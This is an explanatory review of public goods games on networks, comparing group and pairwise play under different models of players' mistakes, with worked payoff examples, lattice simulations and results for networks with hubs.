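# Public goods and shared-resource games on networks when players make mistakes: how group play differs from pairwise play

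## The games, the networks and the kinds of mistake

In a public goods game, each player can contribute to something that the whole group shares, including those who contribute nothing. Flood defences are a standard example. The game can also model organisms that make no decisions. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) introduces it with a colony of microbes, some of which use energy to release a chemical that benefits the whole colony. In the closely related shared-resource games, players draw on a common stock, such as a fishery, and can take too much.

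The simplest models put everyone in one group or draw groups at random from a large population. But most people deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours, so many researchers place the players on a network, where each one plays only with those nearby. The modeller must then choose whether neighbours play in pairs or in larger groups that share one good, and how players make mistakes, since nobody picks the better option every time.

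### One group of five

In the linear public goods game, each of the G members of a group either contributes 1 or contributes nothing. An organiser adds up the contributions, multiplies the sum by a number r greater than 1, and splits the result equally among all G members, including those who paid nothing (the free-riders). Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, write the payoffs in terms of N, the number of *other* members who contribute:

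contributor: r(N + 1)/G − 1

free-rider: rN/G

With G = 5 and r = 3 the formulas give these payoffs:

| Other contributors in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor earns | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Free-rider earns | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A contributor beside two other contributors gets 3 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.8, while a free-rider beside the same two gets 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. The gap is 0.4 in every column because each unit contributed returns only r/G = 0.6 to its contributor, whatever the others do. When r/G, the normalised return, is below 1, a player loses by contributing, and the only Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player can gain by switching alone) has nobody contributing. Yet all five players earn 2 each if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. When r exceeds G, the dilemma disappears and contributing is the better choice for everyone.

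A second comparison in the table is just as important. When three members of the group contribute, each of them earns 0.8 and each of the two free-riders earns 1.8. Whatever the value of r, a free-rider earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, consider what happens when the group is the entire population. If r is larger than the number of players, a player who works out the payoffs should contribute, but a process that favours whoever earns more will probably still end with everyone free-riding. So players who compare their own options and players who compare themselves with others can make opposite choices in the same game. This conflict disappears when groups are drawn at random from a large population, and Perc, Jordan and colleagues put the switch from free-riding to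 contributing at r = G for players who imitate. A network lies between these two cases, since neighbours share some of their groups and not others.

The comparison case throughout is the pairwise game on the same network, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The two-player game is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns more by free-riding whatever the partner does, but two contributors do better than two free-riders. Its simplest form is the donation game, where a contributor pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) calls the donation game the harsher dilemma, because a contributor to a public good always gets back a share of its own contribution, while a donor gets nothing back unless somebody else donates too.

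### Placing groups on a network

There are two common ways to form groups from a network. The older one makes a group of each player and their neighbours. On a square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, each group has five members and each player belongs to five groups, one centred on themselves and four centred on their neighbours. The player makes the same choice in all five groups, and their total payoff is the sum of the five payoffs.

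The other way is to list the groups directly. A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can join more than two players, and each hyperedge is one group. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) uses this setup, with payoffs that depend only on how many other members of the hyperedge contribute. If every hyperedge has two members, the hypergraph is an ordinary network and the game is pairwise. A hypergraph lets a modeller vary group size without also changing who knows whom, which the older construction does not allow.

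In these group games, people with no direct link end up in the same game. On the square lattice, a player shares groups with twelve others, only four of whom are neighbours. The player shares two groups with each neighbour and each of the four diagonally adjacent players, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line.

### When a group game is a sum of pair games

For the linear game, these overlaps translate exactly into pairwise games. Suppose every two members of a group play a donation game in which a contributor gives the partner r/G and pays (1 − r/G)/(G − 1). A contributor has G − 1 partners, so pays 1 − r/G in total, and receives r/G from each of the N other contributors. The contributor's total payoff is rN/G − (1 − r/G) = r(N + 1)/G − 1, the same as in the group game. A free-rider receives rN/G and pays nothing, which also matches the group game. In the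 group of five with r = 3, each contributor gives 0.6 to each of four partners at a cost of 0.1 apiece. A contributor grouped with two other contributors therefore gets 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.8, as in the table.

Chalub and Souza state that, in general, a group game reduces to a two-player game if each member's group payoff equals the average that member would earn by playing every other member separately. They show that this requires payoffs to be linear in the number of contributors. The two-player game they obtain is a prisoner's dilemma whenever r lies between 1 and G, and they note that it is not the two-player public goods game. With r = 3, for example, a public goods game between two people would return 1.5 to the contributor for each unit contributed, so there would be no dilemma. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, obtain the same two-player matrix by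 averaging payoffs over randomly drawn groups.

On a network, the linear group game is a pairwise game on a wider network that links all players who share a group. *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which the weight of the link between two players is the number of groups they share. With r = 3 on the square lattice, a contributor gives 1.2 to each neighbour and each diagonal player, gives 0.6 to each player two steps away in a straight line, and loses 2.0 in all. Where groups differ in size, as they do around a well-connected player, the weights must also account for group size.

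The translation covers only the payoffs. Players may still copy others only along the original links, so a group game usually corresponds to a model with two networks, a wide one for playing and a narrow one for copying. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) uses such a split when it relates the public goods game on a hypergraph to a donation game on the "replacement network", along which strategies spread.

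Nonlinear games generally have no such reduction. Suppose a good is worth 6 to each of three people but appears only if at least two contribute. A free-rider beside two contributors gets 6, so in a sum of pair games each contributor would have to give the free-rider 3. With only one contributor, the free-rider would then get 3, but actually gets nothing. No choice of pair payoffs fixes this. The same problem arises with synergy, where each further contributor adds more than the last, and with discounting, where each adds less. Gokhale and Traulsen write both with a factor ω, so that the second contributor adds ω times what the first added, the third ω² times, and so on. The payoff is linear only when ω = 1.

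This may seem to contradict the 2013 review by Perc and colleagues, who argue that group interactions cannot in general be reduced to a sum of pairwise ones and illustrate this with a linear group of three. Their general claim is right, because most benefits do not grow linearly. It also holds for the linear game if the pair game must be the two-player public goods game with the same r. But the illustration goes too far, because donation games between every two members, with suitably chosen payoffs, reproduce the linear group of three exactly.

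Group play can differ from pairwise play on the same network because the benefits are nonlinear or because groups reach further across the network than pairs do. With linear payoffs, only reach can cause a difference. Researchers disagree about whether nonlinear payoffs produce behaviour that pairwise games cannot.

### Copying errors, choice errors and random errors

Most models let one randomly chosen player at a time reconsider their strategy. They differ in what information that player uses and in how they model mistakes.

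**Imitation.** Under the imitation rule, which physicists call the Fermi rule, player x looks at a randomly chosen neighbour y and copies y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y)/K])

where P_x and P_y are the two players' total payoffs and K is the noise. If the payoffs are equal, x copies with probability one half. When K is near 0, x copies almost every neighbour who earns more and almost none who earns less, and when K is very large, copying is a coin toss. In the group of five with three contributors, where the payoffs are 0.8 and 1.8, noise of K = 0.5 makes a contributor copy a free-rider with probability 0.88 and a free-rider copy a contributor with probability 0.12. For group games on lattices Perc and colleagues divide the payoff gap by GK instead of K. A player in five groups adds up five payoffs, and the division corrects for the number and size of the groups, which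 would otherwise make group players look less error-prone simply because more was at stake.

**The logit rule.** Here the player ignores the neighbours' earnings and compares its own two options, given what the others are doing now. It contributes with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(U_f − U_c)/K])

where U_c and U_f are what it would earn by contributing and by free-riding. A member of the group of five who sees two others contributing compares 0.8 with 1.2, and at K = 0.5 contributes with probability 0.31. At K = 0.1 the probability drops to 0.02. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) sets the rule out under its other name, log-linear learning.

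In the linear game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 − r/G per group whatever the others do, so under the logit rule their choices don't affect the player's decision. Each player contributes with a fixed probability that depends only on r, K and the number and size of the player's groups. The rest of the network's structure affects linear games only when players copy one another. For players who weigh their own options, it matters only when benefits have thresholds or are otherwise nonlinear.

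Under **uniform error**, a player takes the better option with probability 1 − ε and the worse one with probability ε, however much payoff the mistake loses. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) made this kind of error a standard tool in economics. In its model, strategies become more or less common according to their current success, and players deviate at random with a small probability in every period.

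**Mutation.** Biologists usually add randomness at the step where a player copies another's strategy. With a small probability μ, the player instead picks one of the available strategies at random.

Imitation is the only one of the four rules that cannot bring back a strategy that has died out. If every player free-rides, there is no contributor to copy, and the population will free-ride for good however large K is. Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2010), in *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, call such a rule non-innovative. Its rate of switching to a strategy includes as a factor the chance of meeting somebody who already uses that strategy, which is zero once nobody does. The logit rule, uniform error and mutation are innovative because each gives every strategy some chance at every update.

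The distinction also matters in coordination games, where players want to match each other. Hwang and colleagues found that copying can leave lasting patches of different behaviour, whereas noisy best response (the logit rule is one version) brings the whole space to a single equilibrium exponentially fast. Copying also complicates simulation. On a small lattice contributors can vanish by chance and never return, so in the 2013 review Perc and colleagues recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side and runs of 10,000 to a million rounds.

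### What counts as an outcome

Without errors, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium. The linear game with r below G has exactly one, but threshold games often have several, for instance one in which nobody contributes and others in which just enough players do. Errors are interesting largely because they favour some of these equilibria over others, and there are several ways to make this precise.

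A **quantal response equilibrium** builds the errors into the equilibrium itself. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that each player chooses better options more often but not always, and expects the others to do the same. The equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that reproduces itself. In the logit version, with identical players, it is a probability p of contributing that solves

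p = 1 / (1 + exp[(U_f(p) − U_c(p))/K])

where the payoffs are now averages over what the others do when each contributes with probability p. In the linear game the right-hand side does not depend on p, and the answer for the group of five at K = 0.5 is 0.31 again. With a threshold, paying is worthwhile only if enough others are likely to pay but not too many, so p stands on both sides and more than one solution may exist. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the error shrinks to zero the logit version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games it singles out one of them.

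The **long-run distribution** gives the share of time, over many rounds, that the population spends in each possible state. If errors can move the players from any state to any other, there is only one such distribution, and it does not depend on the starting state. Imitation without mutation does not meet this condition, because the population can never leave a state in which everyone contributes or no one does. For such processes, researchers instead study how long contributors survive, or how likely contributing is to spread from one player to the whole population. They compare that probability with 1/n, its value in a population of n players if payoffs had no effect.

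Under the logit rule, the long-run behaviour of games with a potential follows an exact formula. A game has a **potential** if there is a function Φ of everyone's choices that changes, whenever a single player switches, by exactly that player's change in payoff. According to *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012), the long-run probability of a state in such a game is proportional to exp(Φ/K), which is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics. In the group of five with r = 3, the potential is −0.4 times the number of contributors, which peaks when nobody contributes. The group's total earnings are 2 times the number of contributors, which peaks when everybody does. Logit players tend towards the state with the highest potential, which need not be the best state for the group.

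A state is **stochastically stable** if its share of the long-run distribution stays above zero as the error rate goes to zero. For logit players in a game with a potential, these are the states where the potential is highest. For uniform errors, the usual method is to count how many mistakes it takes to move the population out of each equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, give an example with two conventions. Two players earn 8 each if both follow the first and 6 each if both follow the second. If they mismatch, the one on the first convention gets 0 and the other gets 4. The first convention is the better reply only when at least about 60 per cent of the others follow it, so the population leaves it if some 40 per cent of players err, but leaves the second only if about 60 per cent do. Uniform errors therefore select the second convention,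 although its payoff is lower.

Bergin and Lipman then allow for the possibility that people who are already doing well experiment less. They set the error rate at ε in the second convention's basin of attraction and at the smaller rate ε^a in the first's. In a large population, any a above 3/2 reverses the prediction. They also prove more generally that, for any long-run behaviour the error-free process allows, some choice of small error rates selects it or something arbitrarily close to it. A claim that errors select an equilibrium therefore means little unless we know what kind of errors they are. Under the logit rule, for example, a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by d has a probability of roughly exp(−d/K) when K is small. Selection depends on the number of mistakes under uniform errors and on their total payoff loss under logit errors, so in some games the two select different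 equilibria.

Stochastic stability also describes behaviour over a very long run. With 100 players in Bergin and Lipman's example, leaving the second convention takes about sixty errors in the same period. If each player errs once in a hundred choices, the chance that a given sixty all err together is 10 to the power −120. Over any observable period, the convention players follow therefore depends on where they began.

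## Imitation with errors on lattices: groups of five against pairs

Under the imitation rule, contributors in pairwise games on many lattices survive the worst conditions when players make a moderate number of mistakes, but in group games on the same lattices, they do so when players make almost none.

### Pairs: some noise helps on some lattices

Physicists found the pairwise pattern first. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki used a game with one parameter, b. Two contributors earn 1 each, a free-rider who meets a contributor earns b, and every other payoff is practically zero. In a large well-mixed population, contributors die out whenever b exceeds 1. On a lattice they can form clusters and support one another, so they may survive at a somewhat higher b. For many values of K, the researchers measured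 the highest b at which contributors survive.

On the square lattice this threshold peaks near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as K approaches 0 or becomes very large. The lattice therefore gives contributors no protection if players never err or if they copy at random.

Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, put the peak at only b = 1.078, so contributors survive on the square lattice only while exploiting a contributor earns at most 8 per cent more than contributing alongside one. In further simulations, players copied each other's noise levels as well as strategies. These began with five noise levels on a lattice of a million players, with b set to 1.05. After about 1,000 rounds only one noise level remained, close to the one at which contributors do best when everybody shares the same K. A moderate tendency to err can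 thus spread by imitation, provided contributors and free-riders both survive long enough. Once either strategy is extinct, all players earn the same and the noise levels drift at random.

On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, players also have four neighbours each, but noise only hurts cooperation. The threshold falls steadily from b = 1.5 at K = 0 as K rises. Szabó and colleagues attributed the difference to overlapping triangles that form a connected path across the whole network. Their third lattice supports this explanation. It consists of fully linked groups of four joined by single links, so it has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but they stay isolated within each group. Its threshold curve was almost the same as the square lattice's.

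Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case* (2006), found the same difference on random regular graphs, where everyone has the same number of randomly assigned neighbours. With four neighbours and hardly any triangles, the best K was about 0.37. On graphs built from randomly joined triangles, the best K was near 0.

They also explained how triangles help. Suppose three mutually linked contributors sit among free-riders. Each contributor earns 2, and each free-rider next to the triangle earns b. One such free-rider copies its contributing neighbour. The newcomer earns only 1 and may soon switch back, but while it contributes it raises that neighbour's income to 3. The free-rider that would complete the next triangle now has two contributing neighbours and earns 2b. If b is below 1.5, this is less than 3, so that free-rider is likely to switch too, forming a second stable triangle.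 Each step needs only players who copy higher earners, so errors can only disrupt this growth. Without triangles, clusters depend on occasional irrational copying to spread.

### Groups: almost no noise is best

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, tested whether the shape of the network matters as much in group play as in pairwise play. They simulated lattices of 400 to 1,600 players a side for up to 100,000 steps, each of which gives every player one chance on average to pass on its strategy. In the pairwise version, each player plays a two-person public goods game with every neighbour, so G = 2. The group version uses the overlapping groups described earlier, one centred on each player. They compared networks by r/G and K/G.

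For each K they looked for the lowest r/G at which some contributors survive:

| Network | Neighbours | Overlapping triangles across the network | Best noise for contributors, pairs | Best noise for contributors, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 4 | no | intermediate | near 0 (groups of 5) |
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | no | intermediate | near 0 (groups of 4) |
| Random regular graph | 4 | no | intermediate | near 0 (groups of 5) |
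| Triangular lattice | 6 | yes | near 0 | near 0 (groups of 7) |

On the square lattice, the pairwise threshold is lowest at an intermediate noise level K and rises at both extremes to r = G, where the dilemma disappears. With groups of five, the threshold instead keeps falling as K approaches 0, and it is below the pairwise threshold at every noise level. On the triangular lattice, the pairwise threshold is already lowest without noise, and moving to groups of seven shifts the threshold curve without changing its shape.

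In groups of five on the square lattice, contributors survive when r exceeds 3.74 and drive out all free-riders when it exceeds 5.49, according to a 2017 review by Perc and colleagues. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (Javarone and Battiston, 2016) gives nearly identical values of 3.75 and 5.5 for K = 0.5 (K/G = 0.1), which correspond to r/G = 0.75 and 1.10. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) reports the group threshold of 3.74 alongside a pairwise threshold of 1.0655 for the temptation to free-ride. These two thresholds apply to different quantities, so comparing the games at equal r/G is more informative.

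The protection is still modest. By the equivalence in the previous section, a group game at r = 3.74 amounts to donation games in which each contributor gives every co-player about 0.75 at a cost of about 0.06 per co-player. At this noise level, then, contributors can survive only if the benefit is at least about twelve times the cost.

### Why groups can do without errors

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to shared groups, which connect players who are not neighbours. On the square lattice, a player's neighbours are not linked to one another, but they all belong to the group centred on that player. Players who affect each other's payoffs therefore form overlapping triangles throughout the lattice.

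A player's five groups contain 20 co-player slots. Given the overlaps counted in the previous section, direct neighbours fill eight of these, diagonal players eight and players two steps away four. The player can still copy only its four direct neighbours, so 12 of the 20 slots belong to players it cannot copy. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, used this count to rewrite the five-group game as one game with weighted co-players.

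Their payoffs give a simple rule for when a contributor earns more than a neighbouring free-rider. Let D be the number of the contributor's slots that other contributors fill, minus the number of the free-rider's slots that contributors fill. The contributor collects r/5 from each of its own five contributions and pays 5 in all, so it is ahead when

r/G > 5 / (5 + D)

In the pairwise version, each player has four slots, one for each neighbour, and the same reasoning gives

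r/G > 4 / (4 + D)

Either way, when r is below G, the contributor must have more contributors around it than the free-rider has. The question is how often a contributor at the edge of a cluster meets that condition.

At a straight border between contributors and free-riders, a contributor can easily earn more than the free-rider across from it. In pairwise play, the contributor has three contributing neighbours and the free-rider has one, so the contributor earns more once r/G exceeds 0.67. In group play, each player belongs to five groups. Other contributors fill 13 places in the contributor's groups and 7 in the free-rider's, so r/G only needs to exceed 0.45.

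But borders do not stay straight. A contributor on the edge may switch to free-riding and leave a notch. With pairs, this free-rider and the contributor directly behind it each have three contributing neighbours, so D is 0 and the free-rider earns more at any r below G. If players never err, it will not switch back, and the contributor behind it may copy it, which deepens the notch. With groups, the free-rider has contributors in 13 of its slots and the contributor behind it has them in 17, because the wider count includes players deeper inside the cluster. That contributor earns more once r/G exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56, so a free-rider who compares itself with that contributor switches back without making a mistake. The notch can still spread sideways along the edge, since the contributors on either side earn less than the free-rider, which helps explain why the simulated thresholds lie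 well above 0.56.

The same arithmetic shows why pairwise play on the triangular lattice does not need errors. A free-rider in a notch has four contributing neighbours out of six, and the contributor behind it has five, so the contributor earns more once r/G exceeds 6/7.

For pairs on the square lattice, moderate noise weakens the effect of the small payoff disadvantage that lets notches deepen, but barely changes the effect of contributors' large advantage at straight borders. In the two-person game at r = 1.9, the contributor behind the notch earns only 0.2 less than the free-rider in it, while a contributor at a straight border earns 1.7 more than the free-rider opposite. At K = 0.4, the free-rider in the notch copies the contributor behind it with probability 0.38, compared with zero without noise. The free-rider at the straight border still copies the contributor with probability 0.99.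 At a much higher K, the large advantage stops mattering too.

If the wider reach of groups is the cause, the benefit of low noise should disappear when players earn only from the group centred on themselves, because their payoff then depends only on their direct neighbours, though the game still has five players. Simulations by Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, support this. They used this payoff on a square lattice of 10,000 players. At r = 4.8, the share of contributors rose with K, peaked at a moderate value and then fell, as in pairwise games. At the lowest noise they tested, K = 0.01, contributors died out below r = 5 and took over above it, as in a well-mixed population.

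Flores and colleagues ran the own-group game on several lattices with K = 0.001. On the square lattice, contributors again died out below r = G. On the kagome lattice, the triangular lattice and a square lattice with eight neighbours, all of which have overlapping triangles, contributors survived between r/G = 0.5 and r/G = 1. Flores and colleagues also showed that the own-group game is mathematically equivalent to a pairwise prisoner's dilemma, with rescaled noise, that each player plays with every neighbour and with itself. A common pot among five people therefore changes the effect of errors only if the players also earn from their neighbours' groups.

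Free-riders also benefit from reach when they are rare. A single free-rider surrounded by contributors has contributors in all 20 of its slots, while each of its neighbours has them in 18. By the rule above, the free-rider earns more than its neighbours as long as r/G is below 1.67, compared with 1.33 for pairs. This fits another finding of Szolnoki and colleagues, that contributors take over completely at a slightly higher r/G with groups than with pairs, at almost any K. Group play on the square lattice widens the range of r in which both strategies coexist, at both ends.

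### Larger groups

Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, tested groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice at K/G = 0.1. The r/G that contributors need fell sharply as groups grew, as might be expected if reach protects contributors. It showed no sign of returning to 1, although very large groups might be expected to bring the population close to the well-mixed case, where everyone plays with everyone and contributors die out below r = G.

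The straight border shows why. Suppose each group is a square block of s by s players, so that G = s². A contributor at the border and the free-rider next to it each belong to s² groups. Each of the contributor's groups lies one step further into contributors' territory than the free-rider's matching group, so it contains s more contributors. Each extra contributor is worth r/G, so the contributor receives an extra s² × s × r/G = s × r. Its contributions cost s², so it earns more than the free-rider when r exceeds s, or equivalently when r/G exceeds 1/s. This threshold is 0.33 for blocks of 9, 0.20 for blocks of 25, and 0.05 for blocks of 400. It falls because, at a fixed r/G, the contributor's extra income grows as s³ while its cost grows as s².

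Szolnoki and Perc also varied whom players could copy: the four neighbours, everyone in the player's own group, or everyone in any of the player's groups. Contributors did best when copying stayed local, and Szolnoki and Perc concluded that contributors benefit when players earn from people whom they do not copy. When players earned only from their own group but copied from all of their groups, larger groups helped contributors least, and the threshold was lowest at an intermediate group size. But contributors never did as badly in very large groups as in very small ones, where they needed r/G to be about 0.915.

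In groups of 301, with r/G at 0.24, contributors at first replaced most of the free-riders. But the few remaining free-riders benefited from being in groups full of contributors and earned so much that they spread again and eliminated the contributors. In groups of five, free-riders advanced along the borders until no contributors were left. The border rule alone would let contributors advance at an r/G of about 0.06 in groups of 301, so the return of rare free-riders is what limits contributors in large groups.

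These effects depend on players keeping the same partners over time. When Flores and colleagues redrew each player's co-players at random from the whole population at every step, contributors survived only above r = G, whether players earned from one group or from all of them. But contribution emerged more easily when Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, let some players choose new interaction groups during the game, although a large share of such players worked against it.

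### Equations against simulations

For years, nearly everything known about these group games came from simulation. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, derived equations that sort players by strategy and by how many of their neighbours contribute, and follow the share of players in each class as they copy one another. On a network where each player has four neighbours, this gives ten classes. The equations ignore loops in the network, so they describe an infinite tree. They compared the equations with simulations on a random regular graph of 100,000 players, mostly for the own-group payoff, and extended them to the five-group and pairwise games in an appendix. The results mostly agreed in overall shape, but the equations do not reproduce the abrupt change in the boundary that the simulations show at low noise near r = 4.

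The equations are most useful at extreme values of K. When K is very large, the copying probability is approximately one half minus a small correction proportional to the payoff gap. Without the correction, players copy random neighbours regardless of payoff. This is the voter model, which on average leaves the share of contributors unchanged, so the direction of drift depends on the correction. Takiguchi and Nemoto show that in the voter model a linked contributor and free-rider have, on average, equally many contributing neighbours. This is the case D = 0 in the rule above, so the contributor earns more only if it gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, with break-even at r = G. The five-group game has the same limit.

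The result also explains why two pairwise studies appear to conflict. In the simulations of Szolnoki and colleagues, contributors could still win at very high noise once r exceeded G = 2. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's game, contributors die out at high noise however large the benefit, because it is a donation game, in which a contributor's own gift always lowers their payoff.

At K = 0 only the sign of a payoff difference matters, and the number of contributors in a group is always whole, so outcomes can change only at certain values of r. For the five-group game these are 25 divided by a whole number. On a tree with r between 25/4 and 25/3, a lone free-rider earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The pair then earns less than the contributors around it, so one of the two switches back. The cluster wanders through the network as it alternates between one and two members, and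 clusters that meet merge until one is left. Szolnoki and colleagues had classed this range as one where everybody contributes, while Takiguchi and Nemoto class it as coexistence. The difference matters little in practice, because on a finite network the free-riders dwindle to a single tiny cluster.

Another, more serious disagreement concerns whether contributors survive at all without errors. For the own-group payoff at K = 0, Takiguchi and Nemoto find that contributors survive above r = 2.5, in both the equations and simulations. Between r = 2.5 and r = 5, a contributor in this game earns more than a neighbouring free-rider exactly when it has more contributing neighbours. The pairwise game of Vukov and colleagues follows the same rule when b is between 1 and 1.5, so without errors the two games are the same process. Yet Vukov and colleagues find that, on the same kind of random graph,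 the pairwise threshold falls to b = 1 as K goes to 0, so contributors disappear.

The older work gives a reason to distrust short runs and local approximations here. Vukov and colleagues simulated up to four million players, averaged over as many as a million steps, and reported that results at low noise depended on the size of the network. They also found that approximations based on clusters of two, five or eight players wrongly predicted that contributors would survive as K approached 0, and that only clusters of eleven correctly predicted extinction. Takiguchi and Nemoto's equations follow each player together with only its immediate neighbours, and most of their simulations ran for 5,000 steps. Contributors may take longer than that to die out. Copying with no errors may also differ from copying with extremely rare ones. Longer runs at K = 0 and at several very small values of K would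 distinguish these explanations.

### How much noise matters in group games

Perc and colleagues, in their 2013 review, concluded from the group diagrams that noise plays "at most a side role" in group games because it does not change the outcome qualitatively, and that differences between lattices disappear. This conclusion is well supported for the lower threshold with payoffs from all groups, because the curve has the same shape on every network in the table and no network has a best noise level above zero.

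Over a wider range of noise levels K, however, noise does change the kind of outcome. Javarone and Battiston simulated the game with groups of five on a square lattice of 10,000 players, with 100 runs per setting and up to a million updates per player. At low noise, everyone free-rides, the two strategies coexist, or everyone contributes, depending on r. As K rises, the range of r that allows coexistence narrows, and near K = 10 it shrinks to the single point r = 5. Beyond that, the population behaves like a well-mixed one, with free-riding below r = 5 and contribution above it, except close to the boundary. At still higher K the final state becomes increasingly random, and at K = 10,000 r has almost no effect on the average share of contributors.

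At a straight border between contributors and free-riders, a contributor earns about 3.2 more than the free-rider opposite when r = 3.74. The free-rider copies the contributor almost with certainty at K = 0.5, but with a probability of only 0.58 at K = 10. Noise this strong removes all of the lattice's benefit to contributors.

Noise does less damage when it differs between players. In a second set of runs, Javarone and Battiston mixed players with K = 0.5 into a population that otherwise decided by coin toss. Coexistence reappeared when only about 3 per cent of players paid attention to payoffs. The coin-tossers copy contributors and free-riders equally often, so on average they push the population in neither direction, and a small minority that responds to payoffs can bias the outcome. The average error rate can therefore be a poor predictor of how a mixed population behaves.

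Lattices still differ at low noise. Flores and colleagues compared groups of five on the square and kagome lattices at r/G = 0.8 and K = 0.001, with players earning from all five of their groups. About 54 per cent of players contributed on the square lattice and 22 per cent on the kagome lattice. In pairwise games at low noise, by contrast, the kagome lattice supports cooperation far better. Each neighbour on the kagome lattice shares three groups with a player. Direct neighbours, whom the player can copy, therefore fill 12 of the 20 places for other players in these five groups, against 8 on the square lattice.

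Whether contributors survive also depends on the starting state. When Flores and colleagues placed a single small cluster of contributors among free-riders, it always died out if it had three members or fewer. Clusters of four to six survived more often on the kagome lattice, while clusters of seven to thirteen survived more often on the square lattice. When only 10 per cent of players contributed at the start, contributors died out on the square lattice but could still survive on the kagome lattice. The square lattice supports more contributors once large clusters exist, but when players make almost no copying errors, a population that starts with too few contributors may never form them.

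## Networks with hubs, where error depends on the number of neighbours

On a lattice, every player has the same number of neighbours and plays the same number of games, so a single K makes everyone equally prone to error. Most social networks contain hubs, players with far more links than the rest. Researchers usually represent such networks as scale-free, meaning that the share of players with k neighbours falls roughly as a power of k. The most common method for building one, the Barabási–Albert model, adds players one at a time and makes each newcomer more likely to link to players who already have many links.

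### One cost per group, or one cost to share

Santos, Santos and Pacheco studied the public goods game on networks with hubs in 2008, using a model that Perc and colleagues describe in their 2013 review. As on the lattice, each player forms a group with their neighbours, so a player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups. But the groups now differ in size. A hub with 39 neighbours forms a group of 40, while a neighbour with three links forms a group of four.

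Contributions can follow one of two rules. Under the first, a contributor puts 1 into every group they belong to, so a hub in 40 groups contributes 40 in all. Under the second, they split a single unit equally among their groups, so the same hub puts 1/40 into each. The first rule suits membership fees, and the second suits people with limited time or money who belong to several clubs.

After each round, every player compares earnings with one random neighbour. They copy the neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour earned more, with a probability that grows with the difference. Players never copy a neighbour who earned less, so the results describe imitation without mistakes.

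When contributors split one cost across their groups, they survive once r reaches 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value they need on lattices. They take over the whole scale-free network at values of r where no contributor survives on a regular one. With four neighbours on average, the survival threshold is r = 1.5. Every player in a Barabási–Albert network with that average has at least two neighbours, so every group has at least three members. A contributor therefore gets back at most half of each unit at this threshold, which makes contributing a sacrifice for everyone. Hubs help much less when contributors pay one cost per group, as *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) also notes.

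### How a contributing hub wins its neighbours and keeps them

Suppose a hub has 39 neighbours, each of whom has three neighbours including the hub, and r = 2. If the hub contributes one unit to each of its 40 groups, it gets back 2/40 from its own group and 2/4 from each neighbour's group. That is 19.55 units, so it loses 20.45. If every player instead splits one unit across its groups, the hub's contribution and the return on it both shrink by a factor of 40, so its loss falls to 0.51. Each neighbour is in four groups, so the hub's income from its neighbours' contributions falls only to a quarter.

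This matters when a free-riding neighbour compares its earnings with the hub's. If contributors are spread evenly among the other players, a contributing hub earns more than that neighbour under the per-group rule only when at least about 39 per cent of the others contribute. Under the split rule, 4 per cent is enough.

A free-riding hub would also earn more than its neighbours, and at first slightly more than a contributing hub. With the split cost and half of the other players contributing, the free-riding hub earns 7.6 and the contributing hub 7.0. But neighbours copy hubs, which raises a contributing hub's payoff and lowers a free-riding hub's. The contributing hub earns 9.7 once all 39 of its neighbours contribute, while the free-riding hub earns 4.9 once all 39 of its neighbours free-ride. The free-riding hub will then probably switch if it compares itself with a contributing hub.

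Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, found this feedback in the pairwise version of the public goods game. It is stronger there because a free-riding hub earns nothing when all its neighbours free-ride, whereas in group play it still benefits when players two steps away contribute to its neighbours' groups. Group play therefore partly protects a free-riding hub from the effects of its own influence.

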